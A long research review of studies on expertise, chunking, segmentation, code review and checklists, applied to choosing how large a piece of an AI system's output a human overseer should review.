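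A programmer can still recognise what a single line does when the lines of a program are shuffled. An overseer who receives one block of an AI's script is in a similar position, although the lines within the block are in order. An expert overseer would probably keep some advantage over a generalist, but would lose whatever part of it depends on structure that spans several blocks.

Experts may also misjudge how much they can handle when familiar structure is missing. When Gobet and Simon's players copied random boards, those below master level worked strictly row by row or column by column on 38% of the boards, while only one master did so, on one board. The masters tended to study a random board in long glances, as if it came from a real game, and Gobet and Simon suggest that the masters overestimated their memory for random boards. An expert who chooses how large a subtask to review might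 make the same mistake when an AI solves a problem in an unfamiliar way.

### Mathematicians and meaningful material

Mathematical material is closer to the technical work that AI systems produce. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) tested 115 people with at least a first degree in mathematics and 109 people of similar age and education from subjects such as law and history. Participants had 20 seconds to memorise each item, which came in a meaningful and a scrambled version. The table gives the average number of units they recalled from the number items and the proof.

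| Material | Mathematicians, meaningful | Others, meaningful | Mathematicians, scrambled | Others, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rows of Pascal's triangle, where adjacent numbers add up to the one below (24 numbers) | 17.1 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| A series that follows the rule n² + 2 (15 numbers) | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| A multiplication table for remainders after division by 7 (36 numbers) | 24.7 | 19.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
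| A theorem with a short proof (36 words) | 12.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

The mathematicians had a reliable advantage on the three number items only when the material was meaningful. They did better on both versions of the proof, but by much more on the meaningful one. Two items with figures did not fit this pattern. The mathematicians remembered graphs better in both versions, and nearly everyone got full marks on the meaningful version of an item with triangles. The mathematicians also scored higher on a test of mentally rotating cubes, so general spatial ability could explain some of their advantage with figures.

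The differences are much smaller than in chess. On the meaningful versions in the table, the mathematicians recalled about 30% to 45% more than the others, while the 1973 chess master recalled four times as much as the beginner. The others had learned mathematics at school, and 20 seconds was probably long enough for them to notice some of the structure. A statistician and a generalist who can read code may be more like these two groups than like a chess master and a beginner.

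If so, the earlier illustration with 24 elements overstated the expert's advantage by assuming that a novice could consider 6 elements at once and an expert 16. If the expert could consider only 40% more than the novice, or about 8, they would need three pieces instead of two. The chance that at least one cut hides a deciding relation would rise from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²), compared with 27% for the novice. This is only a rough guide, because how much someone remembers after 20 seconds is not the same as how much they can consider at once.

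In every row of the table, the non-mathematicians remembered more of the meaningful version than the mathematicians did of the scrambled one. The right piece size could therefore depend at least as much on how clearly an AI organises its output as on who reads it.

### Whether experts escape the limits of working memory

People with the same expertise still differ in working-memory capacity. If experts rely on chunks and long-term memory, these differences should matter less as expertise grows. If they still matter, two equally knowledgeable statisticians might need subtasks of different sizes.

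Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick tested this by having pianists play music they had never seen before. Sight-reading depends on working memory because pianists read ahead of the notes they are playing (Association for Psychological Science, *Musical Skill Reflects Working Memory Capacity in Addition to Practice Time*). The 57 pianists had practised for from 260 to more than 31,000 hours (Association for Psychological Science, *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*).

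In *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences* (2010), Meinz and Hambrick report that practice accounted for nearly half of the variation in how well pianists played at sight. Working-memory capacity also made a difference, and they found no evidence that its effect shrank with practice. That is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Delaney's view that experts have no fixed limit in their own field. However, a study of 57 people could easily miss a moderate decline in the effect. Playing at sight is also an unusually demanding test, because the pianist can't stop to reread a difficult bar. An overseer can usually reread an AI's work, so capacity may matter less in reviewing it.

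Researchers also disagree about whether experts remember more than novices because they have greater working memory capacity. People with more working memory may be more likely to become experts, in which case chunks might contribute little to their memory for random material. Sala and Gobet doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the experts in many of the studies they reviewed were older than the novices, and working memory declines with age. They also cite a 2013 meta-analysis in which memory for chess positions improved with skill but declined with age.

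This reply is compatible with the pianist study, because knowledge could account for most of the difference between experts and novices while capacity accounts for some of the differences among experts. Research on mathematicians also suggests that selection plays a part. Meier and colleagues report that mathematicians generally do better than other people on tests of intelligence and working memory. When researchers matched the groups for intelligence, the mathematicians were better only at some tasks with numbers. Researchers who compare statisticians with generalists in an oversight experiment should therefore measure working memory as well as domain knowledge. Otherwise, they may attribute to knowledge an advantage that partly comes from capacity.

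### From remembering to judging

Overseers can usually look again at the material they check for errors, so memory for a five-second view is only indirectly relevant. Copying tasks are somewhat closer to oversight because people can look back at the board. In Gobet and Simon's 1998 experiment, masters studied each real position for 29 seconds in total and looked back at it 2.5 times on average. Strong amateurs needed 77 seconds and looked back about seven times. On random boards, even the masters took 97 seconds. Knowledge may therefore save an overseer time and rereading even when nothing has to be memorised, although people can copy a position accurately without knowing whether it is good.

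High recall scores can also come from filling in what is usually there, a habit that would be risky in a reviewer. Chase and Simon cite an earlier finding that people can get more than 44% of a position right by setting up a typical one from master games. In the mathematics study, someone who recognised Pascal's triangle could calculate the numbers they had forgotten. Both strategies work because the material follows the usual pattern. If one number in the triangle were wrong, a mathematician might notice that it broke the rule, or might write down the correct number without noticing the error. Experiments that use only correct material can't show which would happen.

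Memory can improve without judgement improving much. *In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) describes an experiment in which two people who knew virtually nothing about chess were trained to memorise positions. Over fifteen sessions, their recall improved and their chunks grew, but they were practising memorisation, not learning to evaluate a position.

The reverse happened in a 1982 experiment by Holding and Reynolds, which Gobet and Simon discuss. Stronger players remembered no more of random positions than weaker players did, but they were better at finding the best move. Gobet and Simon reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while thinking ahead, which a memory test on the starting position can't measure. Even if they are right, the memory test missed an advantage that showed up when players chose a move.

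Some of what helps experts remember is closer to judgement. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes an argument by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang that familiar patterns alone can't explain experts' memory for chess. Experts also use strategic ideas such as the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour as several pawns. Two boards can both contain a bad bishop without sharing any visible pattern of pieces. Similarly, a statistician might recognise that two scripts both reuse test data, even though the code looks completely different.

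Gong and colleagues suggest asking chess players to choose a move first and then testing what they remember. In an oversight experiment, people could review an AI's output for errors and then answer questions about its contents. Their answers would help show whether someone who missed an error had lost track of the material or had remembered it and still seen nothing wrong.

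## Learning experiments that vary piece size for novices and experts

Memory experiments usually show everyone the same material and compare how much they remember. Some educational psychologists have varied the size of the pieces they teach, giving a lesson whole to some people and in parts to others. They then check whether the format that works better depends on what the learner already knew.

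Many of these experiments looked for the expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps novices stops helping people who know more, or even harms them. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains the effect through working memory. Novices who get no guidance have to search for a solution by trial and error, which leaves little working memory for learning. Guidance makes up for the knowledge they lack. People who already have that knowledge must reconcile the guidance with what they know, which leaves less working memory for anything else.

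Researchers use the same name whether the support harms the more knowledgeable group or just doesn't help them, but the difference matters for oversight. If small pieces help novices and make no difference to experts, an organisation can give everyone small pieces with little loss, but if they make experts perform worse, it has to identify the experts and give them larger ones.

### Animations cut into segments

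In *Using segmentation to support the learning from animated soccer scenes*, Khacharem, Spanjers and colleagues (2013) tested 48 expert and novice soccer players with animations that were continuous, cut into large steps or cut into small steps. After studying a scene, the players reconstructed it from memory and rated their mental effort. Novices learned more when the animation was cut, and most when the steps were small. Experts learned about equally well from all three versions, but they reported less effort with the cut versions and replayed them less often.

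Spanjers, Wouters and colleagues (2011), in *An expertise reversal effect of segmentation in learning from animated worked-out examples*, found a similar pattern with students learning to calculate probabilities. The segmented animations paused for two seconds after each segment, then continued automatically. Students who knew less reached the same test scores with less effort when they saw segments. Segmenting did not make learning more efficient for students who knew more. Even without higher scores, the reduced effort could help novice overseers who judge pieces all day.

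Rey, Beege and colleagues (2019) combined 56 investigations of segmenting and found that it generally improved learning. But on tests of retention, learners with high prior knowledge gained more from segments than learners with little or none. The retention result contradicts both experiments and *Segmentation of Animations* (2012), a doctoral thesis from Maastricht University that found segments useful only for beginners.

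Both groups in the soccer and probability experiments studied the same material, which is an advantage over an analysis across many studies, where the results can mislead if the more knowledgeable learners also happened to get harder lessons. But an experiment with 48 people could easily miss a modest benefit for the experts among them, so it is uncertain whether knowledge generally reduces the benefit of segments.

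A basketball experiment whose experts were professionals gives another reason for doubt. *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements* (Khacharem, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 players from the third division of the French league with 20 students who knew the rules but had never played for a club. Everyone studied five attacking moves, each on a separate visit. Each move had a video and a spoken commentary, which ran together, one after the other, or in short alternating segments. Participants saw each move once and then reconstructed it on a screen. The table gives their average scores.

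| How the players studied the move | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Video and commentary together | 75 | 59 |
| Short segments, commentary first | 83 | 53 |
| Short segments, video first | 82 | 48 |
| Whole commentary, then whole video | 67 | 35 |
| Whole video, then whole commentary | 64 | 29 |

When the video and commentary alternated, short segments helped the professionals almost as much as the novices, raising the professionals' scores by about 17 points and the novices' by about 18. With long segments, viewers had to remember all of the commentary until the video arrived, or all of the video until the commentary arrived, and the professionals' twelve years of competitive basketball did not make up for that. An overseer faces a similar problem when an AI puts its explanation at the end of a long document, although the overseer can scroll back.

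Novices did best when they saw and heard everything together, while professionals reconstructed the moves best from short alternating segments. Khacharem and colleagues suggest that the professionals formed a picture of the play from the first segment and used the second to check it. If so, that checking is closer to oversight than most of what learning experiments measure. A statistician could read an AI's description of one step, work out what the code ought to do, and then look at the code. A generalist who can't predict the code would probably do better seeing the code and the explanation together. But the commentary always described the video correctly, so the basketball experiment did not test whether the professionals could detect a mismatch.

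### What a cut changes besides size

Cutting an animation into segments also gives the viewer pauses to think and shows where one step ends and the next begins. Spanjers, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2010) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of How Segmentation of Dynamic Visualizations Optimizes Students' Learning* that earlier studies could not separate these effects, because every pause also marked the end of a segment. A later experiment, which Spanjers and van Gog worked on, separated them by showing 161 secondary-school students animations with no cuts, with pauses, with a brief darkening of the screen between steps, or with both. The results suggested that the pauses and the marking both contributed, in different ways.

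An overseer can read a document at their own speed and pause at any point, and an AI can mark its steps with headings. A large but well-organised piece might therefore give an overseer much of the benefit of segments while still showing how the steps relate. None of these experiments tested this, because the material disappeared as the animation moved on, so they probably overstate how much small pieces would help someone reading a page.

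Where a cut falls also matters. Spanjers and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Boltz, in which people watched an episode of a television series with commercials either between events or in the middle of them. People remembered less when commercials interrupted events. Doubling the number of commercials improved memory when they fell between events and worsened it when they fell in the middle. Similarly, cutting a script every ten lines might work less well than making the same number of cuts between the steps of the analysis.

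Attending to small units can also make it harder to see the whole. In experiments from 1989 and 2000, people who divided a video into smaller events remembered more of them. But in a 2006 experiment by Zacks and colleagues, people asked to mark small events were worse at putting pictures from the video in order than people asked to mark large ones. The hospital script's fault is one of order, because it chooses its measurements before it sets the test patients aside. Someone who concentrates on each small step might remember every step and still not notice that two are in the wrong order.

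If experts naturally think in larger units, having somebody else divide the material into small pieces might hinder them more than it hinders novices. Adams and Wiley found in *Breaking it Down* that expert ballet dancers divided a 50-step sequence into fewer, larger chunks than novices did. Other studies are less clear. Spanjers and colleagues cite one in which people marked larger units after watching the material several times, and two in which expertise, training or familiarity did not affect unit size.

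The researchers consulted experts about where to divide the probability animations, so the students who knew less benefited from divisions that experts had helped to make. This somewhat supports the idea that an organisation with few experts should have them divide the work. In another experiment, students who had to divide worked examples themselves put in more effort than other students but did not learn more. Letting novice overseers choose their own pieces might similarly add to their work without improving their judgement.

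### Accounting problems, whole or in parts

The best evidence that small pieces harm people who know more comes from first-year university accounting students, since none of the soccer and probability results shows such harm. A typical problem asked how many kilograms of material a factory should buy for February. The student worked out the change in the stock of finished products (3 units) and added February's expected sales (120 units) to get the number of units to make (123). At 50 kilograms each, these needed 6,150 kilograms of material, a figure the student then adjusted for the change in the stock of material.

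Students in the isolated-elements group filled in three working cells of a spreadsheet before entering the answer. Students in the interacting-elements group had to enter the whole calculation as one formula in a single cell, with no space for rough workings. Both groups practised for 30 minutes with worked examples available, then took a ten-question test without them.

Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) tested 171 students this way in *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction*. Students who answered at least three of five questions correctly before the lesson counted as more knowledgeable. The table gives the average scores on the final test, out of ten.

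| Students | Isolated elements | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable (110) | 5.98 | 5.15 |
| More knowledgeable (61) | 7.08 | 8.36 |

The more knowledgeable students did significantly better with the whole problem than with isolated elements. The less knowledgeable students scored higher with isolated elements, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

In an earlier experiment with the same formats, the significant difference was among the novices instead. Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2010), in *Interactions between the isolated–interactive elements effect and levels of learner expertise*, reported that less expert students benefited from isolated elements and more expert ones learned more from the whole. But in 2015 Blayney and colleagues noted that the novices accounted for most of this effect, and that the format made no significant difference to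 the more experienced students.

They attribute the contrast to how much each class already knew. Students averaged 1.6 out of 5 on the preliminary questions in the earlier experiment and 2.6 in the later one. Even the less knowledgeable group in the later class averaged about 1.6, so its members may have known too much to need much help. This is plausible, but they proposed the part about the less knowledgeable group after seeing the results. Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that the better format changes as people learn, but neither shows both a significant benefit for novices and significant harm to experts in the same class.

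In a third accounting experiment, researchers randomly assigned 104 students to work on complex problems whole or in parts, and also varied the material. Parts were better for novices and whole problems were better for students who knew more, but only when the material had high element interactivity, meaning that students had to consider many elements together.

This result is the most useful of the three for setting piece size because it shows that the effect depends on the combination of person and task. The same overseer might therefore need different piece sizes within one output. In the hospital script, piece size probably matters little for the lines that load files and rename columns, but it could matter a lot for the steps that choose the measurements, split the patients and test the model.

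### Whether matching is worth the trouble

The 2015 article also includes a direct test of matching piece size to expertise. Eighty-five students answered the same five preliminary questions. In one group, the spreadsheet gave isolated elements to those who got fewer than three right and whole problems to the rest. In the other group, it chose the format at random. The matched group averaged 7.17 on the final test and the other group 5.97, a significant difference.

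That result suggests that a short quiz could help match overseers to pieces, but the gain may be partly luck. In the experiment with 171 students, the better format raised scores by about one point on average. Random assignment should give about half of the students the better format, so matching should have raised the average by roughly half a point, but the gain was 1.2 points.

The experiment also compared matching only with random assignment, so it can't show whether matching does better than the best single piece size. An organisation would want to know that to justify testing its overseers. The students averaged fewer than two correct answers on the preliminary questions, so most of them probably counted as novices, and giving everyone isolated elements might have worked nearly as well as matching.

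A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod suggests that the broader effect is real. It combined 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Learners with low prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Learners with high prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average novice with high support did better than about 69% of novices with low support, and the average knowledgeable learner with low support did better than about 67% of those with high support.

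On average, then, support that helps novices harms experts, rather than just failing to help them. Isolated elements harmed the accounting students by about 0.57 on the same scale, which is not unusually large. The eLearning Coach's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies* adds that helping novices had a stronger effect than withholding help from experts. So if an organisation can't tell how much someone knows, giving too much support seems slightly safer than giving too little.

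But "support" in these studies covers many things besides smaller pieces, such as worked examples and added explanations. The average could show a clear reversal even if segmenting alone rarely harmed anyone, and the soccer and probability experiments suggest it rarely did. Learning & the Brain reports that the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. If the same holds for oversight, matching subtask size to the overseer's expertise would matter more for an AI's statistical analysis than for its essays.

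### From learning to judging

No one in these experiments had to find a mistake. The animations and worked examples were correct, and the researchers measured what people remembered or could do afterwards. A student who calculates the factory's purchases correctly has some of the understanding an overseer would need, but might still approve a finished spreadsheet that subtracts the wrong month's stock.

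Another problem is that the accounting students took their final test after practice, because the aim was for them to learn, whereas an overseer needs to perform well while reviewing the pieces. The more knowledgeable students learned less from isolated elements, but they may still have made fewer mistakes on the practice problems that presented elements in isolation. If so, small pieces could help experts judge an AI's work as they review it, even while teaching them less about how such work fits together.

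Most of the "experts" were also not very expert. Blayney and colleagues say their participants were "not actual 'experts'", only students who knew relatively more. They came from extra tutorials for students who felt they needed help, and one more correct answer out of five could move a student from one group to the other. Kalyuga also uses the word narrowly, for someone who can do a particular kind of task fluently, and says that even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The reversal thus appears at modest levels of knowledge, which suggests that differences among ordinary evaluators could matter. It is weaker evidence about professional statisticians, whose advantage over a generalist is much greater. The professional basketball players, the most expert people in any of these experiments, did not do better with long segments.

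The accounting formats differed in more than the size of the pieces. The working cells showed students which quantities to calculate and in what order, while students given the whole problem had to realise for themselves that they needed the production figure before they could calculate the material. Students who already knew this may have done worse with the cells because they had to follow somebody else's method. An overseer given a small piece with no suggested method might not have this problem. For novices, on the other hand, the ban on rough workings made the whole problem harder than it would be for an overseer who can take notes.

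Every learner in these experiments saw all the parts. Students given isolated elements filled in every working cell and combined the results themselves, so they had all the information the other group had. In a plan such as Ought's, where each part goes to a different person, small pieces could hurt experts' performance more than they did here, because the experts would lose information that only they could have used.

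## Studies of professional judgement: whole or in parts

Researchers have compared how well professionals judge other people's work when they assess it as a whole and when they assess it in parts. This task is closer to AI oversight than learning from a lesson is, because a reviewer has to notice what is wrong. Most of the studies vary either the size of the parts or the expertise of the judge, but not both. Only a few come close to testing whether the best size depends on the judge's expertise.

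### Splitting a code change

Many software teams use code review, in which a second programmer reads each change to a program before the team accepts it. An overseer who checks an AI's code does much the same job. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting a change helps the reviewer, with twelve professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. Participants first added three features to an arcade game of about 3,000 lines to become familiar with it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes to the game, which contained three planted errors.

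Half of the reviewers received all the changes in one submission. The other half received two submissions, one that gave an enemy in the game new behaviour and one that reorganised existing code.

| | One submission | Two submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

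Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it rests on seven comments. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the number of errors found. In screen recordings, reviewers with split changes more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One reviewer of the combined change, for example, complained that only one part of the program used a certain method, when other parts used it too.

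The earlier calculation, in which ten separate verdicts led to many false alarms, assumed a fixed error rate for each piece. These reviewers seem to have made fewer false alarms per piece when the pieces were smaller, so splitting may produce fewer false alarms than that calculation suggests. But this work was easy to split, because the two changes had different purposes, the same person reviewed both, and everyone could look at the rest of the program. These conditions might not hold in a plan such as Ought's.

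The experiment tests only the effect of piece size. Di Biase and colleagues balanced the two groups by experience, but did not compare how splitting affected more and less experienced reviewers. That comparison would have had only about seven people in each subgroup.

### Errors that span several places in the code

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) compared changes that differed much more in size. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor none of them had worked on.

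Reviewers could see some of the errors in one place, but they usually had to combine information from several places to find the others. In the small change, for example, one part of the code expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but another part supplied the new one first. The table gives the average share of each kind of error that reviewers found, calculated from the published averages.

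| Change | Lines shown | Errors visible in one place | Errors spanning several places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 50% of 2 | 76% of 1 |
| Large, mostly reorganised code | 490 | 35% of 7 | 35% of 2 |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 41% of 7 | 21% of 3 |

The errors differed in difficulty, so most of these percentages are not directly comparable. But the spanning errors in the small change and in the 490-line change were all of the same type, with two values in the wrong order. Reviewers found 76% of them in the small change and 35% in the large one. Tiredness probably explains little of this difference. Although reviewers always saw the small change first, when they were freshest, they found about the same share of these errors in the 490-line change whether it came second or last.

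Small pieces can therefore help people find errors that involve several places, as long as one piece contains all of those places. Cutting the 490-line change between the two conflicting parts would have created a cross-piece error.

Forty-five of the reviewers also took a test of working memory, in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores correlated with the number of spanning errors they found (.24) but hardly at all with the number of other errors (−.01). This fits the theory that working memory limits how many elements a person can relate to each other. However, finding spanning errors correlated more strongly with the time people spent on the reviews (.44) and how regularly they reviewed code (.31). Baum and colleagues conclude that people largely learn to be good reviewers, although these correlations can't establish causation.

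If large changes overload working memory, they should be especially hard for people with less working memory capacity. Baum and colleagues looked for this pattern and found nothing close to statistical significance. They point out that reviewers may have put less effort into the large changes than those changes needed.

Dropout may also have hidden part of the effect. Ninety-two people submitted the small review, but only 50 completed all three. Those who dropped out had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. If large pieces drive away weaker reviewers, the results from those who remain will understate the harm of large pieces. The study tests whether the effect of piece size depends on the reviewer's working-memory capacity, but not whether it depends on domain knowledge.

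Baum and colleagues also tried reordering the parts of a large change, which could make it easier to follow without splitting it. In one comparison, reviewers found a median of 8.7 errors per hour when related parts were close together and 5.5 when they were scattered. For the 11 reviewers with lower working-memory scores, the medians were 10.1 and 5.3. Neither difference was statistically significant, and another comparison gave mixed results. Rahman and Codabux surveyed developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* and report that the default order of files may cause reviewers to miss bugs, and that 66% of reviewers asked for an order they could customise. Reordering deserves a larger test because, unlike splitting, it keeps the whole output in front of the overseer.

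### Estimating a quantity in parts

People can also split a numerical estimate into parts. To estimate the yearly cost of hospital readmissions, someone could estimate the number of readmissions, the average stay and the cost per day, then multiply the three. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 people either a direct question or the same question split into parts. People who answered in parts made better judgements, especially on problems they knew little about.

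MacGregor and Armstrong looked for the limits of this method in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities, either directly or in parts. The table shows how far off the typical estimate was. A factor of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct answer.

| Quantity (for the United States unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct estimate off by a factor of | Estimate in parts off by a factor of |
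|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
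| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Working in parts improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers, some of them enormously. It worsened three of the four estimates of smaller numbers, though only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that people should split an estimate only when the answer is both uncertain and extreme.

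Whether splitting a question into parts helped did not depend simply on how familiar the quantity was. People said they knew most about the presidents and the coin, and for these the parts made little difference. Splitting made estimates worse most of all for Argentine immigration, which people rated as slightly less familiar than world wheat production. One of the parts was the population of the United States, which MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed people would know, but the typical answer was off by a factor of almost two. People also disagreed as much about each part as they did about immigration itself, so splitting the question had not made it any easier.

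Errors in the parts multiply. Suppose the correct figures for the hospital are 1,000 readmissions, 5 days each and $2,000 per day, which makes $10 million. Someone who overestimates each figure by 20% gets 1,200 × 6 × $2,400 = $17.28 million, which is 73% too high. If they underestimate the length of stay by 20% but still overestimate the other two figures, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is $11.52 million, or 15% too high.

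A similar calculation shows why the same split could help one person and harm another. If someone is typically off by a factor of 1.5 on each of three parts, and the errors are independent, their final answer will typically be off by a factor of about 2 (1.5^√3 ≈ 2.02). A generalist whose direct estimate would be off by a factor of 10 should therefore work in parts, but a health economist whose direct estimate would be off by a factor of only 1.5 should estimate directly, unless their error on each part is considerably smaller than that.

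The experiment doesn't test this prediction, because knowledge varied between the quantities and not between groups of judges; it didn't, for example, compare bankers with other people on bank failures. It comes closer to showing an interaction than the code-review experiment with split changes does, since it shows that the value of splitting depends on what people know about the whole and the parts. But making an estimate is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's estimate, and an overseer who starts from an AI's figure may stay too close to it.

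MacGregor and Armstrong suggest having a small group estimate both the whole and the parts, and splitting the problem only if the group agrees more closely on the parts. An organisation could easily do the same with a few overseers before choosing the size of subtasks. However, agreement is an imperfect guide because people can share a mistake.

People's feelings about the task were an even worse guide. People who estimated in parts tended to rate their knowledge and accuracy lower than those who estimated directly, even though their estimates of large numbers were usually much better. Both groups were overconfident. The direct estimators expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who worked in parts expected 33%, and 9% did. An overseer could similarly prefer to judge a whole task because it feels easier, even while doing worse at it. This counts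 against the view that a piece is small enough when it feels manageable.

### Checklists and overall ratings

A judge using a checklist sees all of the work, then answers many small questions about it instead of one large one. Medical schools have compared the two approaches in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which candidates move through a series of short practical tests called stations. The examiner either records on a checklist whether the candidate took each expected step, or gives a global rating of the quality of the performance, overall or on a few broad scales.

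Regehr and colleagues (1998) found that experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores, and more valid when compared with candidates' level of training and with independent evaluations of how the operations turned out. Giving the experts a checklist too did not improve their ratings. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) studied psychiatry and reported the finding that gives their paper its title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One plausible reason is that an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, and so tick fewer boxes than a student who asks everything on the list. An AI that solved a problem soundly but in an unusual way might fail a checklist for the same reason.

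Later research has been more favourable to checklists. Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in 2015 and concluded that the evidence for checklists was stronger than people had thought. In one study, internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took 27 stations over three rounds of an examination. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings rose without checklist scores at only one. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart scans, found that both methods could distinguish levels of skill and that the checklist was more reliable. Its checklist had five-point items, whereas most earlier ones had offered only yes or no.

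The kind of question may therefore matter more than the number of questions. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports scores for 144 people on three scales. Scores on nine broad competencies correlated .85 with the overall rating, while scores on a checklist of specific steps correlated only .19. Scores on a written knowledge test were related to the overall rating and the nine competencies, but not reliably to the checklist. So examiners could score nine parts separately and still reach much the same verdict, although their general impression of a candidate may have influenced all nine scores.

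*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes a shift in checklist design from yes-or-no items towards "key features" and "chunked" items that can carry different weights. A reviewer using a chunked item for the hospital script might check whether the final test was independent of every earlier choice. If the checklist were instead split into small steps, the reviewer might check only whether the script has a test group, and the faulty script would pass.

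However, these comparisons mostly concern the candidate's skill. In *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, for instance, expert and novice surgeons scored almost the same on a checklist (10.0 and 9.4) and differed more on broad scales (23.5 and 18.9), though neither difference was statistically significant. In AI oversight, the candidate corresponds to the AI and the examiner to the overseer. To learn whether checklists suit less expert overseers, researchers have to vary the examiner's expertise.

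In *Rating the quality of teamwork*, expert and novice raters scored medical teams in simulated emergencies on eleven specific items and on one overall scale.

| | Novice raters | Expert raters | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the eleven items | 30.4 | 27.0 | 0.40 (p = .08) |
| Overall rating | 7.1 | 6.1 | 0.57 (p = .02) |

Novices were more generous than experts on both measures. The gap was somewhat larger on the overall rating, as one would expect if specific items made up for some of the novices' lack of knowledge. But the two gaps differed by 0.17 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, even though only one of them was statistically significant. The items also didn't remove the novices' generosity, since novices gave significantly higher scores than experts on four of the eleven. In AI oversight, such generosity would mean approving too much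 bad work.

Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, had six novice and six expert raters score videos of 12 students using both a checklist and an overall rating. This study comes closer than the other examination studies to testing whether the effect of a judgement's size depends on the judge's expertise. But all the novices came from one school and all the experts from another, so the design can't separate expertise from differences between the schools. Everyone also completed the checklist first, which may have affected the overall rating.

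There is some evidence that checklists help people find errors as well as score performances. The Swiss research magazine Horizons reports that a 70-participant University of Zurich study, led by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves, found that checklists can make code review more efficient. But people using a checklist also learn where to look, so a benefit from using one doesn't show that smaller judgements are better in themselves. For example, the statistician's rule about test patients would help a generalist even if it were the only item on the list.

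It is plausible that checklists suit less expert judges, but nobody has shown this convincingly. There is stronger evidence that checklists miss some of what experts see, mainly for lists of small yes-or-no steps. An organisation could ask its expert overseers for an overall verdict as well as answers to the items, and look closely at outputs where the two differ.

### Checking a proof line by line

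Mathematical proofs resemble much of the work that people may want AI to do, because every step has to follow from earlier ones and one bad step can ruin the whole. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared how 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students checked six short proofs on a screen. The participants said whether each proof was valid, and cameras recorded where they looked.

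Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these every time, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgements, about the rate expected from guessing. The mathematicians did not take reliably longer than the students. But the mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs, splitting 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Some objected to the style and others to unstated assumptions. If experts disagree this much about half a page of elementary mathematics, researchers who use an expert's verdict as the correct answer in an oversight experiment should probably ask several experts, or plant errors that nobody would dispute.

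The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more time on the words that connect the formulae. The mathematicians also looked from one line to another more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the students. Nearly all the difference came from moving back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from the one before.

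They tested this explanation on a nine-line proof. Some of its lines needed a reason that the proof didn't give, while others only introduced a definition. The mathematicians looked back from a line to the one before and returned about 15 more times where a reason was needed than where it wasn't. For students, the difference was five. This supports the explanation only moderately, because six of the eight steps between lines needed a reason, so people who looked back more often everywhere would also tend to show a larger difference.

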